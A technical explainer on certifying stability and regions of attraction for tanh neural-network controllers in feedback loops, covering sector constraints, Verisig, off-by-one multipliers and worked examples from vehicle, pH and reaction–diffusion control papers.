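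In the tanh test above, the higher degree raised the computation time from 2.0 to 462 seconds. That degree came from the multipliers, because Newton and Papachristodoulou applied the multipliers to sectors and not to the subtraction formula. In a ReLU network with five layers of eight neurons, quadratic multipliers made the bounds nearly exact but raised the time from 3.3 to 688 seconds.

For ReLU, polynomial methods start from an exact polynomial description of the function. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses this description to certify polynomial systems under ReLU control with semidefinite programs. Tanh has no such description. The subtraction identity doesn't supply one because it still contains tanh(a − b), and replacing that term with a − b turns the equation into an inequality.

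### The sigmoid as the solution of a differential equation

An exact polynomial description does exist if we allow derivatives, since the sigmoid satisfies σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Verisig, a tool that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this equation to verify feedback loops. For a pre-activation x, it considers the function g(t) = σ(xt) of an artificial time t. This function starts at g(0) = 1/2, ends at g(1) = σ(x) and obeys

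dg/dt = x · g(1 − g).

The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation y′ = y(1 − y), and tanh satisfies y′ = 1 − y². Both right sides are polynomials, so a layer can be evaluated by solving a polynomial differential equation over one unit of artificial time, after which the next layer starts. Verisig combines these equations with those of the controlled system and passes them to a program that encloses all their solutions. The activation requires no approximation, but the enclosures do, and their errors accumulate with the number of layers and time steps.

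### Which constraints suit which proof

Using several sectors improves bounds on outputs but, like the range constraint, does little for a Lipschitz certificate. Beyond x = 2, the sectors confine the function to a narrow band, but the function can still rise arbitrarily steeply over a short distance within it. The certificate therefore needs slope bounds or the subtraction formula.

In a stability proof with constant multipliers, sectors centred away from the equilibrium can't contribute, for the same reason as the range constraint. Polynomial multipliers avoid this problem because they can vanish at the equilibrium. If v is the deviation of the state from the equilibrium, we can multiply any valid sector constraint by v², and the product is zero at the equilibrium, as the proof requires.

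| Approach | Fit to the curve | Main cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | Exact at its centre, loose in the bends on wide intervals | One multiplier per neuron | Output bounds, and stability if centred at the equilibrium |
| Several sectors | Exact at each centre | One multiplier per sector | Tighter output bounds |
| Optimised lines | Best convex enclosure on a bounded interval | Gradient steps, no semidefinite program | Output bounds on bounded input sets |
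| Lines with splitting | As close as required | Number of cases can grow exponentially | Output bounds to any accuracy, given enough time |
| Subtraction formula | Slope limit follows the saturation | Polynomial optimisation | Output bounds, small-change gains and stability |
| Verisig | Exact equation, approximate solution sets | Enclosing the solutions layer by layer | Reachable states of a feedback loop over a finite time |

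## Tanh networks in feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a network's output changes the state of a system, called the plant, and the new state becomes part of the network's next input. A proof about the loop must cover every future time step, so an interval that holds at the start is useful only if it continues to hold. The proof usually aims to show that the state returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance. With tanh neurons, this is often true only for starting states close enough to the equilibrium. These states form the loop's region of attraction, and a certificate gives a smaller set that provably lies inside it.

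### A controller with limited force

Consider the loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7 tanh(x).

Without control, the state of the plant x⁺ = 1.2x moves 20% further from zero at each step. A controller with a single tanh neuron counters this by subtracting 0.7 tanh(x). Near zero, the loop behaves like x⁺ = 0.5x. Far from zero, the neuron saturates and the correction stays below 0.7 in magnitude, while the plant drifts by 0.2|x| per step, so a state with |x| > 3.5 can't return to zero. For positive x, the drift and the correction balance when 0.2x = 0.7 tanh(x), at about 3.4935. A state that starts at 3 moves to 2.90, 2.79 and 2.65 and converges to zero, while one that starts at 3.6 moves to 3.62 and 3.65 and grows without limit.

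Global stability is therefore false. The global sector [0, 1] can't even prove stability near zero, because it contains the zero function. To see what a proof needs, write y for tanh(x) and factor the decrease of x²:

x² − (x⁺)² = 0.49 · (y − (2/7)x)((22/7)x − y).

The right side is a sector expression, so the state moves closer to zero exactly when (x, y) lies strictly inside the sector [2/7, 22/7]. On the interval [−r, r], tanh lies in the local sector [tanh(r)/r, 1]. This sector fits inside [2/7, 22/7] whenever tanh(r)/r > 2/7, which holds for every r below 3.4935. Each step then brings the state closer to zero, so the state stays in [−r, r] and the local sector remains valid at the next step. The whole region of attraction therefore follows from the local sector bound. For r = 3, the bound also gives a decrease in the state's magnitude of at least 3.2% per step.

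### Stability at full gain and with the activations off

Research on stability conditions for neural control loops predates the recent work on verification: La Bella and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Barabanov and Prokhorov. In La Bella and colleagues' own setting, the tanh neurons belong to a recurrent network that engineers have trained as a model of the plant, and the controller is linear. Write z for the state vector. With the controller in place, the loop has the form

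z⁺ = A₀z + B tanh(Cz),

where A₀ collects everything that bypasses the activations. Their global condition needs this loop to be stable both at full activation gain, where its matrix is A₀ + BC, and with the activations off, where it is A₀. In the scalar example these two numbers are 0.5 and 1.2, so the condition fails.

It also fails for every loop of this type with integral action. The integrator in the controller adds up the tracking error so that no constant error can persist. If the model's activations output zero, the integrator receives no input and keeps its value. The matrix A₀ then has an eigenvalue of 1, but a stable matrix needs all its eigenvalues to be smaller than 1 in magnitude.

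The condition has to fail here, because it would prove global exponential stability, which this loop doesn't have. Global exponential stability means that the distance to the equilibrium halves within some fixed number of steps, however large that distance is. But the model's outputs are bounded, so the integrator can change by at most some amount c per step. From a distance D it needs at least D/(2c) steps to get halfway back, which grows with D. The loop might still return to the equilibrium from every starting state, but not at a global exponential rate.

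### When bounded outputs give a global proof

Bounded outputs can also help a global proof, provided that nothing bypasses the activations. Take the network

z₁⁺ = tanh(1.2z₁ − z₂), z₂⁺ = tanh(0.7z₁ − 0.5z₂).

When both tanh slopes equal 1, the loop's eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.2, so it is stable near zero. Global sector bounds alone can't prove anything stronger, because they constrain each neuron separately. They allow the second neuron to output 0 while the first passes on its input unchanged, in which case z₁⁺ = 1.2z₁ and z₁ grows at every step.

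After one step, however, both states lie between −1 and 1 wherever they started. The pre-activations then stay within ±2.2 and ±1.2, and the neurons satisfy the local sectors [0.443, 1] and [0.694, 1]. The function

V = (1.2z₁ − z₂)² + 0.1z₁²

decreases for all four combinations of the extreme gains. It is convex, so it also decreases for all gains in between, and every trajectory converges to zero. An unstable plant rules out this argument, because a controller with bounded outputs can't pull in distant states. The proof then has to start from a limited set of states and show that they never leave it.

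### Certifying an ellipsoid around the equilibrium

Yin and colleagues do this for a linear plant z⁺ = Az + Bu whose input u comes from a feedforward network. The region they certify is an ellipsoid around the equilibrium z\*:

V(z) = (z − z\*)ᵀP(z − z\*) ≤ 1.

The method has five steps.

1. Run the network at z\*. This gives every neuron an equilibrium pre-activation x\* and output y\*.
2. Assume that each first-layer pre-activation stays within some distance δ of its equilibrium value.
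3. Propagate these intervals through the later layers.
4. For each neuron, compute a sector centred at (x\*, y\*) that holds on its interval. For tanh, the upper slope can be 1, and the lower slope is that of the flatter chord from the centre to an end of the interval.
5. Search for a matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λᵢ that satisfy two conditions.

The search in step 5 is a semidefinite program. Its first condition says that V decreases. With Δxᵢ and Δyᵢ for the deviations of neuron i from its equilibrium values, it reads

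V(z⁺) − V(z) + Σ λᵢ(Δyᵢ − αᵢΔxᵢ)(βᵢΔxᵢ − Δyᵢ) < 0

for all deviations that aren't zero. Biases cancel in the deviations, so the equilibrium need not be at the origin. The other condition keeps the ellipsoid small enough for the assumption in step 2. If w is the row of weights into a first-layer neuron, the neuron's pre-activation deviates from equilibrium by at most √(wP⁻¹wᵀ) on the ellipsoid, so the program requires wP⁻¹wᵀ ≤ δ².

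Induction over time shows that a state that starts in the ellipsoid stays there. This is needed because the sectors hold only on the intervals, and the intervals hold only while the state is in the ellipsoid. Suppose the state is in the ellipsoid at step k. Then the first-layer pre-activations lie in their assumed intervals, and interval propagation bounds those of the later layers. All the sectors therefore hold at step k, so the sum in the first condition is nonnegative and V must decrease. The state is then still in the ellipsoid at step k + 1. Since V falls at each step by at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance from z\*, the state converges to z\*.

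In the scalar loop, the first-layer weight is 1, so setting δ = r gives P = 1/r², and the ellipsoid is the interval [−r, r]. The program has a solution for every r below 3.4935.

The program is convex only for a fixed δ. Increasing δ leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the largest ellipsoid. Other nonlinear parts of the loop can have their own constraints. In a test with an inverted pendulum, the angle θ stays within ±0.73 radians, where θ − sin θ lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. A local sector also describes the motor, whose torque is limited to 0.7 newton metres.

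### Constraints that link successive time steps

A sector lets a neuron's gain jump from one step to the next. If the pre-activation stays at 1, the sector [0, 1] allows the outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, although tanh would give 0.762 every time. To exclude such sequences, a constraint has to compare the neuron with itself at another time. Yin and colleagues use a constraint that control engineers call off-by-one. For slopes in [0, 1] it says that

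Σ yₖ[(xₖ − yₖ) − (xₖ₋₁ − yₖ₋₁)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to any later step N, and the pair before k = 0 counts as zero.

A single term can be negative while the sum stays positive. If the pre-activation goes from 2 to 1, the first term is 0.964 × 1.036 = 0.999 and the second is 0.762 × (0.238 − 1.036) = −0.607, so the sum is 0.391. For the alternating sequence above, the sum is −1 after the second step, so the constraint rules that sequence out.

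The proof uses e = x − y, the amount by which tanh reduces its input. Both y and e increase with x, so y is an increasing function of e. Let G(e) be the area under that function from 0 to e. Because the function is increasing, yₖ(eₖ − eₖ₋₁) is at least G(eₖ) − G(eₖ₋₁). These differences add up to G(e) at the last step, which is never negative, so the sum of yₖ(eₖ − eₖ₋₁) is never negative either. Zames and Falb published a wider family of such constraints in 1968 that also includes comparisons between steps further apart. In effect, the pair constraints for neurons with a shared function are applied to one neuron at several times.

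The off-by-one constraint uses each neuron's previous value of e, so the analysis needs one extra state per neuron to store it. For a plant with 4 states and a network of 64 neurons, the matrix P then has at least 68 rows instead of 4. The certified region is the slice of the larger ellipsoid where all the stored values are zero, as they are at the start.

### The vehicle test

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint on a car that follows a lane at 28 metres per second. The plant has four states: the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. It sets the steering angle, which has a hard limit of 30 degrees. The certificate also allows for an unknown actuator error with a gain of up to 0.1.

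With first-layer intervals of ±0.6, the program minimised the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries. A smaller trace generally means a larger ellipsoid.

| Constraints | Trace of P | Determinant of P⁻¹ | Largest feasible δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sectors | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.67 |
| Local sectors and off-by-one | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.4 |

The determinant is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume, not to the volume itself as the paper states, so the volume grew by a factor of about 1.85 rather than 3.4. The last column shows a clearer gain, because with the extra constraint the proof works for much looser sectors.

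The lower end of the first-layer sector (tanh(r)/r) and the slope of tanh at the end of the interval give a rough idea of how much saturation these certificates cover. The equilibrium is at zero in all these loops.

| Loop | First-layer interval | tanh(r)/r | Slope at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | ±0.1 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Vehicle, comparison above | ±0.6 | 0.895 | 0.712 |
| Vehicle, largest with off-by-one | ±1.4 | 0.632 | 0.216 |
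| Scalar loop | ±3.49 | 0.286 | 0.004 |

In the pendulum certificate, the first-layer neurons are linear to within 0.3%. For inputs up to ±0.6, they keep at least 89% of their full gain. These certificates mostly avoid saturation in the first layer, although large weights could push next-layer neurons into saturation. The scalar loop reaches far into saturation because it remains stable at any gain above 2/7. With 64 neurons, the proof must hold for every combination of gains the sectors allow, including many the network can never produce.

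### A regional condition for hard saturation

Engineers faced a similar problem before neural controllers, because motors and valves have hard limits. The usual model is the clipped line, sat(x), which is flat beyond ±1. Its dead zone,

dead(x) = x − sat(x),

is the part of the command that the actuator can't deliver. The global sector says that dead(x) · sat(x) ≥ 0. There is a stronger statement:

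dead(x)(sat(x) + h) ≥ 0

for every x and every number h between −1 and 1. If |x| ≤ 1, the dead zone is zero and so is the product. If x > 1, the dead zone is positive, sat(x) is 1, and 1 + h can't be negative. The case x < −1 mirrors this one.

The number h can be any linear function Hz of the state that satisfies |Hz| ≤ 1 on the region in question. The program can search for H and P together without first guessing an interval. The condition uses saturation directly because it relies on the output being at its limit whenever the dead zone is active.

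A hard-saturated version of the scalar loop, x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7 sat(x), shows the effect. On [−r, r] with r ≥ 1, we can choose h = −x/r, and the condition then bounds dead(x) between 0 and (1 − 1/r)x. Since x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.7 dead(x), the loop's gain is at most 1.2 − 0.7/r. This is below 1 for every r < 3.5, which gives the exact region of attraction, |x| < 3.5. For a single neuron, this choice of h does no better than a local sector. With several states, H can combine them in any way, whereas a local sector ties each neuron's bound to its own pre-activation.

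The condition fails for tanh, because tanh bends away from the line y = x before it saturates. If tanh(x) replaces sat(x) and x − tanh(x) replaces dead(x), then at x = 0.5 and h = −1 the product is 0.038 × (0.462 − 1), or about −0.020, but the condition requires it to be nonnegative. La Bella and colleagues offer two ways around this.

### Bounding the gap between sat and tanh

One way keeps the condition for hard saturation and adds a bound on the difference between the two functions,

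g(x) = sat(x) − tanh(x).

The gap between tanh and the unit saturation is g(x) = sat(x) − tanh(x), where sat clips x to [−1, 1]. For positive x, g(x) is never negative, and the ratio g(x)/x rises until x = 1, where it equals 1 − tanh(1) ≈ 0.238406, and then falls. Since g is odd, the ratio has the same bounds for negative x, so g satisfies the sector bound [0, 0.2385] for every x. A program should use 0.2385 because 0.2384 is slightly below the true maximum.

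The amount by which tanh reduces its input splits into the dead zone and the gap:

x − tanh(x) = dead(x) + g(x).

The proof treats the dead zone dead(x) and the gap g(x) as separate unknowns. The regional condition limits dead(x), and the sector bound limits g(x). Each neuron now has two unknowns and two multipliers, and the program is still convex with H as one of its variables.

In the scalar loop, this gives a much smaller region than the true one. The loop is now x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.7 dead(x) + 0.7g(x). On [−r, r], its gain is at most

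0.5 + 0.7(1 − 1/r + 0.2385),

which is below 1 only for r below about 1.91. The loss comes from adding two worst cases that never occur together. The gap is largest relative to x at |x| = 1, where the dead zone is still zero, and it has almost vanished by the time the dead zone is large.

The gap bound has another weakness, close to the equilibrium. It holds globally and doesn't get tighter on small intervals, so it allows the neuron's gain to be as low as 0.762 arbitrarily close to zero. The loop

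x⁺ = 6x − 5.5 tanh(x)

is stable near zero, where it behaves like x⁺ = 0.5x. At a gain of 0.762 it would multiply the state by 1.81, so the method certifies nothing. La Bella and colleagues prove that their condition has a solution for some small enough gap bound whenever the loop is stable at full gain, but for tanh the gap bound is fixed at about 0.2384.

### Narrowing the sector

The alternative drops the clipped line. For a number κ > 0, La Bella and colleagues use the constraint

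x(tanh(x) − κ(x − tanh(x))) ≥ 0,

which holds on an interval [−r, r] that shrinks as κ grows. Rearranging gives tanh(x)/x ≥ κ/(1 + κ), so this is the local sector [κ/(1 + κ), 1] in another form. The table gives the interval for several values of κ, rounded down.

| κ | Lower end of the sector | Interval for tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.286 | ±3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | ±2.98 |
| 1 | 0.500 | ±1.91 |
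| 2 | 0.667 | ±1.28 |

For the scalar loop, the condition is κ > 0.4, and the certified region is again exact. For x⁺ = 6x − 5.5 tanh(x), κ must exceed 10, and the certified region, about ±0.55, is also exact. In general, sector narrowing has a solution for large enough κ if and only if the loop is stable at full gain, so the requirement that ruled out integrators no longer applies.

Since κ multiplies other unknowns, the program isn't convex in all the unknowns together. La Bella and colleagues first search for a κ that makes the problem solvable. They then raise κ in small steps, solving a convex program at each step, and keep the largest ellipsoid. Yin and colleagues' search over δ serves the same purpose, but starts from the width of the first-layer intervals.

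### The pH process

La Bella and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated process that neutralises a chemical solution. The input is the flow of an alkaline liquid, and the output is the solution's pH. They trained a recurrent tanh network with three states on 30,000 samples taken 25 seconds apart, and it reached a fit of 73% on validation data. They then designed a linear controller with an integrator, aiming for both a large certified region and a small response to disturbances.

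| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Global sector | No solution |
| Gap bound | Larger regions, numerical trouble above 3 network states |
| Sector narrowing | Smaller regions, a solution at every tested size up to 50 states |

The gap bound gave a larger region here than sector narrowing, although it does worse in the scalar loop. This is probably because, with four states in the loop, H can be fitted to the shape of the region, while the published search for sector narrowing uses the same κ for every neuron. Neither method is better in general, so it makes sense to run both on a small network.

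With either method, requiring a smaller response to disturbances reduced the certified region. The controllers also brought the simulated process to a pH of 7, but the certificate applies to the trained network. With a fit of 73%, the network differs noticeably from the process, so its region of attraction may not be valid for the process.

The network's internal states are also not measured, so the controller relies on an observer, a program that estimates them from the input and the measured pH. Guaranteed limits on the state are more useful than a single estimate for checking whether a certificate applies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, design observers that use global bounds on the activations to compute a lower and an upper limit for each state variable while the system runs. If the box between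 these limits lies inside a certified ellipsoid, the true state does too.

### One sector for the whole network

Treating every neuron separately takes most of the computing time in these methods. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) avoids this for positive systems, whose states never become negative. For networks without biases, it computes a single local sector for the entire network by passing linear bounds from layer to layer. A stability proof then needs little more than checks at the two ends of the sector. The loop's matrix must have no negative off-diagonal entries at the lower end and be stable at the upper end. This kind of shortcut is known to fail for general systems.

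Their example is an unstable plant in continuous time,

ż₁ = −7z₁ + 5z₂ + u, ż₂ = 6z₁ + z₂ + 2u,

with a network that reads z₁ + z₂ and returns u. If u = k(z₁ + z₂), the off-diagonal entries of the loop's matrix are 5 + k and 6 + 2k, so k must be at least −3. The matrix is stable if k < −37/29, or about −1.276. The network therefore has to keep its ratio of output to input between −3 and −1.276, and it does so as long as z₁ + z₂ stays below 12.2.

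The sum z₁ + z₂ could start below 12.2 and rise above it for a while, so the certified set must be smaller. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues use a weighted sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ that never increases along trajectories. The smaller weight is 0.42 times the larger, so z₁ + z₂ can grow by a factor of at most 1/0.42. If a nonnegative starting state has z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5.12, the sum therefore stays below 12.2 and the state converges to zero.

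The calculation took 0.0005 seconds, compared with 1.03 seconds for the method of Yin and colleagues, and gave a larger region. But that region covers only nonnegative states, whereas an ellipsoid around zero covers states of all signs. The paper also gives a larger elliptical region, but the researchers checked the decrease only at sampled points of its boundary, which is good evidence but not a proof. The speed comes from reducing the network to two slopes, which works well here because the researchers trained the network to imitate a conventional controller with a nearly proportional response.

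### Tanh controllers for reaction–diffusion systems

Some plants, such as those described by reaction–diffusion equations, have infinitely many states. These equations describe a quantity that spreads out and feeds its own growth, such as the temperature along a rod that produces heat. A controller that sets the temperature at one end has to stabilise the temperature along the whole rod. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues trained tanh networks for this task in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L² Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) and *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026).

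They write the profile as a sum of fixed wave shapes, called modes. The amplitude zₙ of mode n follows

żₙ = (q − λₙ)zₙ + βₙu, with λₙ = (n − 1/2)²π².

For q = 22.5, the value in the 2026 paper, the first three growth rates are 20.0, 0.29 and −39.2. Only two modes are unstable, so the network receives only their amplitudes. Its training data come from a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem before every action and limits the control input to ±30. This limit alone restricts the region of attraction because, with |β₁| = 2.22, no input within it can bring back the first mode once its amplitude exceeds 3.33.

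The certificate uses local sectors and an ellipsoid for the two amplitudes that the network takes as input, much like the method of Yin and colleagues. The infinitely many other modes are harder to handle because, although they decay on their own, the control input also excites them (spillover). The 2025 paper claims stability in the usual mean-square sense. Its proof requires the sum of βₙ² over the neglected modes to be finite. In the paper's own example, βₙ² equals 2λₙ, which grows without limit, so the sum is infinite and the proof fails for that example.

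The 2026 paper weights each neglected mode by 1/λₙ in the quadratic function. The relevant quantity is then the sum of βₙ²/λₙ², which is finite. This sum is 0.099 with two modes in the model and 0.067 with three. In the experiments, adding the third mode also enlarged the certified region for the two unstable modes. However, the weights weaken the guarantee, because the measure of distance that provably shrinks gives little weight to fine ripples in the profile.

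Training alternates between improving the imitation and enlarging the ellipsoid. Since each training step can invalidate the earlier sectors, Biazetto and colleagues recompute them for the final network and accept that network only if all the conditions hold. Giving more weight to enlarging the ellipsoid produced a larger certified region but a slower controller that followed the expert less closely.

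The network's main practical advantage over the predictive controller is speed. In the 2026 tests, the network with two inputs took 8.33 microseconds per control action on average. The predictive controller took 17.276 milliseconds, which is about 2,074 times as long and most of its 20-millisecond sampling period. The stability proof for the network uses the bounded outputs of tanh only to show that the equation with the network in the loop has a solution at all times, not to enlarge the region.
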